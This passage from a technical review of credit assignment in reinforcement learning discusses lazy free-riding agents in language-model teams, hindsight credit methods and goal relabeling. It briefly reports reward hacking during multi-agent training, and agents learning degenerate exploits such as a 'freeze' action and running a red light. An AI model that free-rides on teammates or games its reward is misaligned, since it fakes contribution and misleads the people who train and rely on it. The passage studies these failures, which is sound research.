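### Lazy agents in a language-model team

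Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, found lazy agents in a team that shares weights in this way. The system, ReMA, uses one language model as two agents that take turns until they have an answer. The meta-thinking agent plans and checks the work, and the reasoning agent carries out the steps. Every turn gets the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right.

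In one example, the team had to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The meta-thinking agent noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, so it calculated 2,520. The reasoning agent replied with a blank and then copied 2,520 as its final answer. In a team trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, the meta-thinking agent asked which letters repeat. The reasoning agent identified both and got the correct answer, 1,260.

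To measure laziness more generally, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to one agent's message and recorded how much its predictions for the next message changed. They call this the message's causal influence. A blank or redundant message should have almost none. They report these scores on MATH-500 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Team | Accuracy | Influence of the reasoning agent |
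|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75.0% | Substantial |
| After ReMA training | 74.4% | Far below the meta-thinking agent's |
| After ReMA training, with a prompt against trivial replies | 75.6% | Higher, but still below its level before training |

During ReMA training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew. This is direct evidence that the reasoning agent came to contribute less. The fall in accuracy is much weaker evidence, since the 0.6-point drop amounts to three problems. Across seven benchmarks, ReMA training raised average accuracy from 50.2% to 52.0%, but a single agent trained with GRPO reached 55.1%, so the second agent did not justify the added complexity.

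### Does the loss reward short conversations?

Zhang and colleagues trace the laziness to a detail of the loss. ReMA divides each conversation's contribution by its number of turns, $T$. If $Z_t$ is the update that turn $t$ would otherwise produce, the actual update is

$$g_t = \frac{Z_t}{T}.$$

They then compare a short and a long continuation of the same conversation that earn the same reward. The sizes of their updates at turn $t$ have the ratio

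$$\frac{\lVert g_t^{\text{short}}\rVert}{\lVert g_t^{\text{long}}\rVert} = \frac{T_{\text{long}}}{T_{\text{short}}}\cdot\frac{1}{\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\lVert Z_t^{\text{long}}\rVert}{\lVert Z_t^{\text{short}}\rVert}.$$

The short conversation has the stronger effect unless the long conversation's undivided update is larger by a factor of at least the ratio of their lengths. If $\kappa = 1$, a two-turn conversation moves the policy twice as far as a four-turn one.

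Because the formula divides credit by the number of turns, a short failure gets a larger penalty per turn than a long one. With a credit of −1, each turn gets −0.5 in a two-turn conversation and −0.25 in a four-turn one. Like GRPO's division by answer length, this should shorten conversations that are going better than the group's average and lengthen those that are going worse. The paper instead concludes that training favours short conversations whether they succeed or fail, on the grounds that a short failure gets a smaller penalty, which is the opposite of what the formula implies.

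Zhang and colleagues also report that over the first 20 training steps, conversations with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than the others. This fits their account, since a preference for short conversations would reinforce lazy ones, but it doesn't show that the division caused the laziness.

Their method, Dr. MAMR, makes three changes. It drops the division by $T$. It gives the reasoning agent a way to discard its earlier work and start again, with a separate reward for doing so when this helps. It also adds a bonus for causal influence, which the algorithm estimates by deleting a message and comparing the probability of the next message with and without it. To steady the estimate, it averages over messages with nearly the same meaning. (The printed formula subtracts in the wrong direction and would reward messages that make the next one less likely, which is presumably a slip.)

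The experimenters then removed each change in turn. These are the accuracies, in percent:

| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMA | 13.3 | 50.0 | 57.9 | 42.6 |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0 | 62.5 | 65.2 | 52.3 |
| Without the turn-count fix | 13.3 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 47.9 |
| Without the influence bonus | 13.3 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 45.3 |
| Without restarts | 16.7 | 57.5 | 63.9 | 50.6 |

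Removing the influence bonus lowered accuracy the most, followed by restoring the division by $T$. The first two columns cover only 30 and 40 problems, so the fall from 20.0% to 13.3% is a difference of two problems. More importantly, the ablations measure only accuracy, so while they show that each change helped the team solve problems, we can't tell from them which change made the reasoning agent less lazy.

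Zhang and colleagues did measure influence for the full method, and both agents' influence rose during training. Some rise is expected, however, because the method rewards influence directly. Influence also differs from contribution. A wrong calculation that misleads the next agent has a lot of influence, and the bonus rewards it as much as a correct one. Unlike a counterfactual baseline, this bonus depends on the message it evaluates and changes the expected update. Dr. MAMR's gains are therefore evidence for rewarding participation as well as correctness, but they provide little evidence about whether counterfactual baselines prevent laziness.

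In a further test, Zhang and colleagues tried to improve the feedback on each turn by adding scores from a model trained to judge individual reasoning steps, but learning collapsed within about 30 training steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking. However, they added the scores to the ratio of new to old probabilities instead of to the credit, which could have destabilised training by itself.

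### CCPO and its claim about free-riding

Li and colleagues designed Counterfactual Credit for Policy Optimization (CCPO) partly to discourage free-riding. CCPO credits the Thinker with the team's reward minus the reward the Solver earns when it answers alone. If the Solver would have been right anyway, the Thinker gets zero credit, whereas a shared reward would give it positive credit.

The paper's theorem limits this claim, because subtracting the Solver's reward leaves the Thinker's expected gradient unchanged. On average, a shared reward does not reinforce a useless message, just as the automatic door's reward does not reinforce pressing the button. The plain subtraction can therefore change only the noise. It also uses a separate run with its own random outcomes, like the third row of the table on noisy credit. That row did better than no baseline but worse than a simple average.

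CCPO's later steps undo most of the subtraction. After the tanh function, the algorithm subtracts the mean over four messages for the same question and divides by their standard deviation. The Solver's solo success rate is the same for all four, so subtracting the group mean would have removed it anyway. If the Solver always fails or always succeeds on a question by itself, the Thinker gets exactly the credit GRPO would have given it with a shared reward.

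On questions that the Solver sometimes answers alone, its separate attempts add luck to the Thinker's credit. Here is one possible group of four, assuming that the Thinker's average contribution so far has been zero:

| Team's answer | Solver's separate answer | Shared reward with GRPO | CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | +1 | +1.41 |
| Wrong | Right | −1 | −1.41 |
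| Wrong | Wrong | −1 | 0 |

The first and last messages get the same credit, although only one led to a correct answer. The Solver saw neither message during its separate attempts, so those attempts contain no information about which message was better.

If the Thinker usually helps, the tanh function could itself still direct learning towards questions where the Thinker is needed. It would stretch the gap between success and failure on questions that the Solver cannot answer alone and compress it on questions that the Solver can. But dividing by the standard deviation removes that weighting wherever the Solver alone always succeeds or always fails.

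The Solver's credit changes more. CCPO combines the normalised reward for the team's answer, weighted by $g$, with the normalised reward for the Solver's separate answer, weighted by $1-g$. The value of $g$ is 0.5 when the Thinker has made no difference on average, and it rises when the Thinker has helped. The formulas don't specify which of the Solver's answers this credit reinforces. If it reinforces the separate answers, it trains the Solver to manage without the Thinker, which would leave the Thinker with less to contribute. If it reinforces only the team's answers, the separate rewards are again just noise.

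Li and colleagues compared CCPO with a shared reward on mathematics problems, using GRPO for both. They also removed the Thinker after training, and the team scores in that test match those of the CCPO-trained models. These are the MATH-500 accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Team, shared reward | Team, CCPO | Solver alone after CCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0 | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8 | 53.4 | 52.0 |
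| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4 | 77.6 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0 | 79.4 | not tested |

Under GRPO, CCPO scored higher on MATH-500 with every model, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, and won 13 of 18 comparisons across all benchmarks. But on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, the largest Qwen2.5 model's score fell from 57.5% to 45.0%. With a different optimiser, GSPO, CCPO won four comparisons, lost three and tied three, and OLMo 3 7B's score on MATH-500 fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and CCPO used extra computation for the Solver's separate answers.

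The removal test measures the Thinker's contribution at 1.4 to 4.6 points, so the Thinker is not entirely idle. But Li and colleagues didn't run the test on teams trained with a shared reward, so it doesn't show whether CCPO made the Thinker more useful. For two of the three models, the CCPO-trained Solver alone scores slightly higher than the whole shared-reward team, so much of CCPO's gain for those models may come from a better Solver.

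### C3 and executed counterfactuals

Counterfactual credit should reduce noise more when the comparison is accurate. Chen and colleagues based their method, C3, on executed counterfactuals, which had ranked messages far more accurately than a critic.

They also derived how noisy the credit is. With $n$ alternative messages and $B$ runs in total at one decision point, the variance that comes from the runs is

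$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B\,(n-1)},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the reward after a given message. For four alternatives with four runs each, this is $\sigma^2/3$. The number of agents does not appear in the formula, and the noise they measured stayed within 10% of it in workflows with two to ten decision points. But a larger team has more decisions to evaluate. A budget of eight alternatives spread over five decision points leaves fewer than two for some of them, and a comparison needs at least two.

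Chen and colleagues then used C3 to train the Reasoner and Actor on Qwen3-4B. For each question, the Reasoner wrote two plans and the Actor answered each of them four times. They compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a central critic, and MAGRPO, which gives every message in a run the same group-based credit. Each method had eight runs per question. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500, with either 512 or 2,048 tokens allowed per message:

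| Method | 512 tokens | 2,048 tokens | Training tokens at the longer limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 88.5% | – |
| MAPPO | 69.3% | 88.9% | 192 million |
| MAGRPO | 74.5% | 89.0% (before training diverged) | 214 million |
| C3 | 82.8% | 89.5% | 120 million |

At 512 tokens, C3 leads MAGRPO by 8.3 points on average over five training runs, far more than the variation between runs. At the longer limit, where each method had only one training run, the lead shrinks to half a point. Some of the advantage at 512 tokens may therefore come from learning to finish within the limit. A difference in implementation could also affect the comparison, because MAPPO divided each message's credit by its length, which can favour long wrong answers, and C3 did not.

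C3 saves tokens because it reuses what came before the decision. Generating two plans and four answers to each takes ten messages, whereas generating eight complete runs takes sixteen. When a third agent was added to check the answer, C3 again scored highest on MATH-500 and used 32% fewer training tokens than MAPPO.

None of these training results measures free-riding. Chen and colleagues define a measure of influence, based on how much knowing which message was chosen helps to predict what the next agent writes, and suggest that a value near zero means the next agent is ignoring the message. They calculated a version of it for a model with fixed weights, but judged the trained teams by accuracy. C3 may have made the Reasoner's plans more useful, or mainly made the Actor better at answering.

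Other evidence on this kind of credit is scarce. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, collected 84 methods, benchmarks and systems up to May 2026. Of these, only C3 explicitly estimated counterfactual credit for individual messages.

### Large teams without individual credit

Teams can also learn to work together without estimates of individual contributions. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents, in which a chief executive hires specialists who coordinate through a message board. Every token that any agent writes gets the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward.

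Under the noisy-credit account, this should be a difficult case, because each agent's credit depends on the work of up to eight others. Yet the average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%, and agents offered each other more help. By contrast, the developers of another system, Kimi K2.5, trained only the agent in charge and froze the rest, partly because they could not tell which agent deserved the credit.

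Several features of the training, none of which requires a counterfactual, may explain why the shared signal was enough. Zarov and colleagues used large batches, which average out noise. All agents share the same weights, so a useful habit learned in one role can carry over to others. With a time limit, idleness also reduces the whole organisation's reward, because agents working in parallel earn more before the deadline.

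Better scores don't prove that every agent contributes. When a single agent could write as many tokens as the whole organisation, it achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain, but took about three times as long. Most of the improvement therefore came from doing more work, and the organisation's main advantage was speed. The increase in reviews and offers of help is evidence against widespread laziness, but it only measures activity, and an active agent can still add nothing to the result.

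## Hindsight credit assignment: separating an action's effect from luck

Much of the noise in an agent's credit comes from luck, and holding that luck fixed usually takes a simulator that can replay the same random events. *Hindsight credit* methods instead use what happened later in the recorded episode to estimate how much an action mattered. With exact calculations, most of them affect only the noise and leave the expected update unchanged. One of them changes the expected update even with a perfect model, and errors in a learned model can also change what the policy learns.

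### Working backwards from the outcome

Suppose an agent takes path A on 25% of its trips and path B on the rest. It finds treasure on 80% of its trips along A and 40% of its trips along B. Overall it finds treasure on half its trips, and 40% of those finds come from path A. So learning that the agent found treasure raises the probability that it took A from 25% to 40%, and lowers the probability that it took B from 75% to 60%.

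Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, turn this change in probability into credit. Write $h(a\mid s,y)$ for the probability that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that it later reached state $y$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{h(a\mid s,y)}{\pi(a\mid s)} = \frac{P(y\mid s,a)}{P(y\mid s)},$$

so the ratio measures how much more likely the action makes the outcome. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus all later rewards, each weighted by its ratio:

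$$q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma^k\,\frac{h_k(a\mid s,s_{t+k})}{\pi(a\mid s)}\,r_{t+k}\Big].$$

The subscript in $h_k$ means that the agent reached the later state after exactly $k$ steps. Subtracting 1 from each ratio gives the action's advantage instead of its value. If the treasure is worth 10, the numbers are:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the outcome | 0.25 | 0.75 |
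| Probability given treasure | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ratio | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Credit from one find | +6 | −2 |
| Average credit per trip | +3 | −1 |

The last row equals the ordinary advantages, since A is worth 8, B is worth 4 and the average trip is worth 5. Finding treasure produces the same credit whichever path the agent took, so an agent that found treasure on path B still becomes more likely to try A. REINFORCE, by contrast, assigns credit only to the action the agent took. The button that does nothing has a ratio of 1, so its credit is zero.

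In practice, a neural network learns $h$ by predicting past actions from the state and a later outcome. This is supervised learning, and it may be easier than predicting future states because there are usually far fewer actions than states. Unlike hindsight goal relabeling, the method keeps the agent's goal unchanged and uses the outcome only to compute credit.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the idea on three small problems, with 100 runs of each. In one, the first decision determined a final reward or penalty, and the states in between looked identical and gave random rewards. Assigning credit by state worked best under this noise. In another, the agent could take a shortcut at any step of a chain, and the method estimated the shortcut's advantage well even when the policy rarely took it.

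### When the return gives the action away

The same paper has a second version, which looks at the total return $Z$ instead of later states. It credits the action taken with

$$\Big(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,Z)}\Big)Z.$$

The subtracted part is a baseline that depends on the action. The proof that subtracting it adds no bias requires that every action could have produced every return possible under the policy. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues point out in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that this condition easily fails. In their example, one option pays 1 and the other −2, and the policy picks them with probabilities of two thirds and one third. The correct advantages are 1 and −2, but the formula gives 1/3 and −4/3, even with a perfect hindsight model.

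Those credits are still higher for the better option, but a small change to the example reverses this. Suppose the options pay 1 and 0.5. Each return reveals the action, so $h = 1$ and an option's credit is its reward times the probability of choosing the other option. When the policy picks the better option 90% of the time, that option gets a credit of 0.1 and the worse one gets 0.45, so the average update pushes the policy towards the worse option. The two credits balance when the policy picks the better option two thirds of the time, and learning settles there. As with other baselines that depend on the action, more data does not correct this.

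### A baseline that knows how lucky the agent was

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber et al., 2021) uses later events differently. In its example, Alice plays football with strangers and makes mistakes, but her team wins because her partner Megan turns out to be excellent. A win pays +1 and a loss −1. Alice's team seemed to have an even chance before the match, so an ordinary baseline is 0 and each of her actions, including the mistakes, gets a credit of +1. Megan's skill is known by the end of the match. If teams with such a strong player win 95% of the time, the baseline should have been 0.9, and each of Alice's actions gets a credit of only 0.1.

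Let $\Phi_t$ be a summary of what happened after the decision. The credit is the return minus a baseline that uses it:

$$c_t = Z_t - V(s_t,\Phi_t).$$

Mesnard and colleagues prove that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged if $\Phi_t$ is independent of the action, given the state. They also prove that the credit estimate is no noisier than with an ordinary value baseline. COMA's use of teammates' simultaneous actions is a hand-designed case of the same idea.

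Independence matters because the baseline would otherwise subtract the action's effect along with the luck. Suppose Alice can pass or dribble. A pass leaves Megan unmarked 90% of the time, and a dribble does so 10% of the time. The team then scores with probability 0.8 if Megan is unmarked and 0.2 otherwise, so passing leads to a goal 74% of the time and dribbling 26%. If $\Phi$ records whether Megan was unmarked, the baseline is 0.8 or 0.2, and both actions get an average credit of zero. Alice never learns to pass, because the baseline subtracts the benefit of passing as if it were luck.

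There are two ways around this. One multiplies the baseline by $\pi(a\mid s)/P(a\mid s,\Phi)$, the inverse of the hindsight ratio. If Alice passes half the time, this restores the correct advantages of +0.24 and −0.24. But the multiplier adds noise, and it is undefined if $\Phi$ rules out an action the policy might have taken. The other way is to learn a summary that contains no information about the action. Meulemans and colleagues describe training a second network to recover the action from the summary, and penalizing the summary when it changes that network's prediction.

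Such a penalty can only remove information that the second network detects. If the summary still contains some information about the action, the baseline will cancel part of the action's real effect, and the policy will learn too little from those consequences.

### Crediting the reward instead of the state

Meulemans and colleagues found a practical flaw in crediting by state. Their method, Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), asks whether the agent would still have got the reward if it had acted differently. It computes

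$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{h(a\mid s,u)}{\pi(a\mid s)} - 1,$$

where $u$ describes the rewarding outcome. It can be the exact state, the size of the reward, or a learned description of the rewarding object.

The choice of $u$ matters because a state can record earlier actions. Suppose an agent picks up a key half the time and later finds an apple whether or not it has the key. It can only reach the state "at the apple, holding the key" by picking up the key, so the ratio is 2 and picking up the key gets full credit for the apple. If the agent skipped the key, skipping gets the credit instead. These errors cancel on average, as they did with the automatic door, but they add noise. If $u$ is only "a reward of this size", finding the apple gives no information about whether the agent picked up the key, so neither action gets credit for it.

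If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, crediting by state becomes identical to REINFORCE. Detailed observations come close to this case. Meulemans and colleagues compare a violin, where a slight shift of the finger changes the pitch, with a keyboard, where the same shift makes no difference as long as the finger hits the right key. Crediting by exact finger position treats the shift as equally important on both instruments.

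COCOA's expected gradient is provably correct if the description $u$ is *fully predictive* of the reward, meaning that once $u$ is known, the earlier state and action give no further information about the reward. Among descriptions that meet this condition, those that give less information about earlier actions produce less noisy gradient estimates (proved for a simplified case with one decision and one final reward).

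The main experiment put a key at the start of a track and a door with treasure at the end. In the longest version, the agent passed about 100 apples on the way, each worth 0.02 or 0.18 at random, and the treasure was worth 0.04. If the agent collects every apple, luck typically changes the total reward by about 0.8 per episode, twenty times the value of the treasure.

With exact hindsight probabilities, COCOA learned to fetch the key almost immediately, as fast as a method with a perfect critic. Both 2019 versions of hindsight credit barely outperformed REINFORCE. With learned models, COCOA still needed fewer episodes than every alternative, and its lead grew with the distance between key and door. In a second task, the agent made choices in five contexts and received the rewards later, mixed together. COCOA again did best, and its learned credit linked each reward to choices made in the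 same context.

### Noise from immediate rewards

Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* that COCOA can be very noisy even with a perfect hindsight model. COCOA applies hindsight only to later rewards and credits an action with its immediate reward as REINFORCE would, so any randomness in that reward adds noise to the update. This problem is mostly hidden in the key-to-door task, because the agent receives no random reward when it picks up the key.

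The paper proposing Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA) compares it with COCOA on a version of the umbrella problem, in which a decision in the morning determines whether someone gets wet in the afternoon. The agent's first action determines whether the final reward is +0.02 or −0.02. At each step before the final reward, the agent receives +0.12 or −0.08 at random. COCOA learned the right first action much more slowly than R-HCA, although both had the exact hindsight probabilities.

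R-HCA applies the hindsight ratio to the immediate reward as well. Given the state and the reward, it averages over the actions that might have produced that reward instead of crediting only the one the agent took. In a one-step problem with two equally likely actions, this cut the variance of the gradient estimate from 5.99 to 0.11. Ramesh and colleagues prove that R-HCA is never noisier than COCOA in one-step problems or when the only reward comes at the end, though it can be noisier in other problems.

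They also find that standard actor-critic methods remain preferable when informative feedback comes soon after the action, and suggest that inaccurate hindsight models may be the main obstacle to wider use. The correct hindsight probabilities change whenever the policy does, so the network has to keep relearning them, usually from the latest episodes alone. A common remedy lets the network default to the current policy's probabilities. The ratio is then 1, so the outcome gives no credit to any action until the network learns probabilities that differ from the policy's.

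### Sharing credit among the decisions in one episode

In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026) argue that earlier methods still fail to separate skill from luck. Their method treats the actions in an episode as members of a team and divides the return among them with Shapley values. To measure what a set of actions contributed, it replaces them with fresh draws from a baseline policy, usually the current one. It reuses the recorded events wherever the new episode matches the old one and simulates the rest.

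They illustrate the problem with a task called SkillLuck. The first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the reward is 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a coin flip decides it. For a policy that acts at random and makes only these two decisions, the credits work out as follows:

| Episode | First action, advantage | First action, Shapley | Last action, advantage | Last action, Shapley |
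|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right last action | 0 | +0.125 | +0.5 | +0.375 |
| Skill branch, wrong last action | 0 | −0.125 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| Luck branch, averaged over the coin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Li, Lee and Bareinboim report that only their method gives the first action more credit in a skilful success than on the luck branch. But the first action loses the same amount when the last action is wrong, so its average credit is zero on both branches. A random policy earns 0.5 on either branch, so the update does not favour the skill branch until the policy has learned to choose the right last action.

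The paper states that crediting each action with its own Shapley value gives the ordinary expected gradient. The table contradicts this, because the last action gets only three quarters of its usual credit and the first action gets the missing quarter. The result holds if every action gets the episode's total credit, which equals the return minus the return of a completely resampled episode. With a fixed baseline policy, this subtracts the same average amount from every policy's score, so the best policy stays the best.

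In experiments, the method learned SkillLuck and a combination-lock task faster than earlier methods, some of which never converged. The full algorithm also replays the parts of past episodes with the most causal influence, and removing either the Shapley credit or the replay hurt performance. Replay changes the data the policy learns from, so the gain doesn't come from better credit alone.

Resampling is harder for language-model agents, because each new branch may require running software or searching the web again. Some recent methods instead ask a model to read the finished episode and judge which steps mattered. Zhang warns that the resulting credit depends on which model does the judging, and that knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution. If an agent guesses which file contains a bug and is right by luck, the judge may well describe the guess as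 the decisive step.

### Which outcomes count as the same

Except in the return-based version, exact hindsight credit does not change which policy is best. A learned hindsight model can change this, because it must treat some outcomes as the same and others as different.

Suppose route A pays 3 half the time and nothing otherwise, and route B pays 1 on 90% of trips. If the model lumps both rewards together as "some reward", and the policy takes each route equally often, the estimates are:

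| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance of some reward | 50% | 90% |
| Hindsight ratio | 0.71 | 1.29 |
| Estimated value | 0.86 | 1.54 |

The policy learns to prefer route B, whatever its starting mix of the two. It ends up maximising how often it gets a reward and ignoring the reward's size. COCOA's guarantee does not apply because the label "some reward" is not fully predictive. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this bias when they suggest grouping similar rewards to reduce noise, though they expect it to be small if the groups are narrow.

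Treating two outcomes as the same can also slow learning when the guarantee holds. In one experiment, the treasure had the same value as one kind of apple. About 50 such apples lie along the track, so the treasure barely changes how often the agent sees that reward. If the agent takes the key half the time, the correct hindsight probability for the key is about 0.505, so an error of half a percentage point would erase the key's credit. The version of COCOA that identifies outcomes by reward size did noticeably worse, while the version with learned object features still did well.

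The learned features also helped when the experimenters made the treasure poisonous partway through training. The agent stopped collecting it almost at once, because the credit model had already learned which action led to the treasure and only the sign of the reward had changed. Agents with ordinary critics had to relearn their value estimates first. This is direct evidence that the way a credit model describes outcomes affects how quickly behaviour adapts when the reward changes.

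We can only infer whether it also affects the acquired goal, because none of these experiments separated two outcomes that had occurred together in training. COCOA's object features come from a network that learns to predict reward from a random policy's episodes and then stays fixed. In the mazes where the cheese is nearly always in one corner, such a network could learn to recognise the corner instead of the cheese. When the mouse found cheese elsewhere, the model might treat that place as ordinary corridor and give almost no credit to the moves that led there. The rare episodes that could teach the mouse to seek cheese would then have less effect than they should.

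This effect is limited because the hindsight ratio multiplies rewards that the agent actually received. Reaching an empty corner gives no reward, so the actions that led there get no credit for it, whatever the model has learned. The model can only assign credit for a real reward to the wrong actions. COCOA also tolerates some error. When Meulemans and colleagues multiplied the exact hindsight probabilities by random factors, its gradient estimates stayed more accurate than those of an ordinary advantage method over a wide range of errors. But these errors were random, and a model that consistently treats the corner as the cheese would push the policy in the same direction every time.

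## Hindsight goal relabeling and the goals it teaches

*Hindsight goal relabeling* means storing an episode as if the outcome it reached had been its goal. If a robot has to push a box to the left side of a table but pushes it to the right, the attempt still shows how to push a box to the right. Relabeling lets the robot learn from such failures before its first success. It sometimes also changes the behaviour that training favours. When outcomes depend partly on luck, relabeling can make a risky action look safe, and more data will not correct the error.

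### Hindsight Experience Replay

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known version of hindsight goal relabeling, usually called HER. It trains a *goal-conditioned* policy, whose input includes a goal as well as the current state, so one network can learn to put a box in many places. The designer supplies a mapping $m$ from each state to the goal it achieves, such as the position of the box. The reward is 0 when the agent has reached its goal and −1 at every other step.

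Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent receives a goal $g$ and acts until the episode ends.
2. The algorithm stores every step in a memory, together with $g$ and the reward.
3. It stores the same steps again with a goal $g'$ that the episode did reach, such as $m(s_T)$, the goal achieved in the final state, and recalculates the rewards for $g'$.
4. It updates the policy on random samples from the memory, which mix original and relabeled steps.

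The last step needs an *off-policy* algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen by a different policy. This is because the agent was aiming for $g$ when it acted, and it might have acted differently if it had been aiming for $g'$. Q-learning can still use the data because it estimates an action's value from the reward and the next state, whatever the reason for the action. The goal affects how the box moves only by affecting how the arm moves.

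A simple puzzle shows why this helps. The agent sees a row of $n$ bits and flips one at a time until the row matches a target. With 40 bits there are about a trillion possible rows, so an untrained agent almost never finds the target and every reward is −1. After relabeling, at least half of the stored episodes contain a success. Deep Q-learning solved the puzzle for up to 13 bits on its own and up to 50 with HER.

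### Experiments with a robot arm

In Andrychowicz and colleagues' main experiments, a simulated robot arm had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, or lift a box to a target in the air. The reward depended only on whether the object was at the target. DDPG, the standard algorithm they started from, solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting new states brought some progress on sliding, while adding hindsight experience replay (HER) solved all three almost perfectly. HER helped even when the target was the same in every episode, although training was faster with varied targets.

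"Hindsight Experience Replay" also reports experiments that rewarded the arm for bringing the object closer to the target. DDPG failed on every task under these shaped rewards, with or without HER. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all, because a clumsy push in the wrong direction lowered its reward.

The choice of replacement goals mattered most for sliding. The best rule picked them from states the agent reached later in the same episode, with four or eight replacements for every original goal. Using more than eight made results worse, because too few samples with the original goals remained.

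When moved to a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining in simulation with small random errors in the box's position, it succeeded in all five.

### Why relabeling is not a baseline

A baseline changes how much credit an action gets for the goal the agent was pursuing, and a group baseline gives no credit when every attempt in the group fails. Relabeling uses those failed attempts as evidence about other goals.

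Hindsight credit, by contrast, keeps the original goal. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) applies it to language-model agents. It compares the probability the model assigns to each of its actions before and after the final outcome is added to the prompt, and uses the ratio to weight the return. An episode with a return of 0 still has a weighted return of 0, and the policy still trains on the original request. HER would relabel the same episode as a success at a different request.

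In a predictable environment, relabeling doesn't change which policy is best for any goal, because each relabeled step records something that happened, with the correct reward for the new goal. Relabeling does change how much practice the network gets with each goal, which can matter when the network is too small, or trained too briefly, to learn them all.

The method also relies on the policy using its goal input, so that it can learn to push left when the goal is "left" and right when the goal is "right". If the policy ignored this input, relabeling would only train it to repeat what it already does.

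### Learning only from lucky attempts

Suppose a robot has to reach the far bank of a river and can cross a rickety bridge. If the bridge holds, the episode counts as a success. If it collapses, relabeling changes the goal to the river bed, where the robot landed, and the episode counts as a success for that goal. The relabeled examples for "far bank" therefore include only crossings in which the bridge held. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this *survivorship bias*.

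The effect is easiest to see when a policy learns by imitating relabeled successes. Suppose the robot takes the bridge on 80% of its trips and a safer ford on the rest:

| | Bridge | Ford |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of reaching the far bank | 50% | 90% |
| Successful trips, as a share of all trips | 40% | 18% |
| Share of the successes | 69% | 31% |

A policy that copies these successes takes the bridge 69% of the time and reaches the far bank on 62% of its trips. If it always picks the more common choice, the bridge, it succeeds 50% of the time. Always using the ford would have succeeded 90% of the time.

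The 69% is the bridge's hindsight probability. Dividing it by the original 80% gives a hindsight ratio of 0.86, against 1.55 for the ford, so hindsight credit correctly favours the ford. Imitation leaves out this division, so an action looks better simply because the original policy chose it often.

Collecting new data can help. If the robot collects new trips with its new policy and imitates only the successful ones, the bridge's share falls to 55% and then to 41%. With a fixed set of recorded trips, it stays at 69%.

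Value learning doesn't copy the robot's habits, but it can still overestimate the bridge. With four replacement goals for every original one, four fifths of all samples have a hindsight goal. Suppose the same proportion holds for the bridge when the goal is the far bank, and that arriving earns 1. The relabeled samples all show a success, while the original ones show a success half the time, so the estimated value is

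$$0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9.$$

Now suppose a certain route delays the reward by five steps. At a discount of 0.95 it is worth $0.95^5 = 0.77$:

| | Bridge | Certain route |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Value learned with relabeling | 0.9 | 0.77 |

The robot learns to take the bridge, even though the certain route is better, whenever relabeled successes make up more than about 55% of the bridge's samples. Collecting more trips in the same proportions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

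Schramm and colleagues derive the size of the distortion. Leaving out the original goal and the time remaining, the chance of seeing next state $s'$ among samples relabeled with $g'$ is

$$P(s'\mid s,a,g') = P(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{P(g'\mid s')}{P(g'\mid s,a)}.$$

On the bridge, the chance of reaching the far bank is 0.5 before the crossing and 1 after a safe one. The fraction is therefore 1/0.5 = 2, and in the relabeled data a crossing that works half the time appears to work every time. If an action has only one possible result, the fraction is always 1, so predictable environments don't have this problem.

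Schramm and colleagues found such behaviour in several tests. In a grid world, the short path to the goal passed a spot with a 75% chance of disabling the robot. HER learned to take the short path and earned less reward than ordinary Q-learning, which took the longer, safe path. In a driving task, HER learned to run a red light.

Another test, taken from earlier work, gave the robot a "freeze" action that moves it to a random place and leaves it stuck there for the rest of the episode. HER learned to freeze every time, because relabeling the place where the robot lands as the goal makes each freeze look like an instant success.

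These results are direct evidence that relabeling can change the learned behaviour even when the reward for each goal is correct, but weaker evidence that the learner has acquired a different goal. The car that runs the red light may still be heading for its destination, with a value estimate that leaves out much of the danger. The robot that freezes doesn't competently bring about any particular outcome.

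### Three corrections

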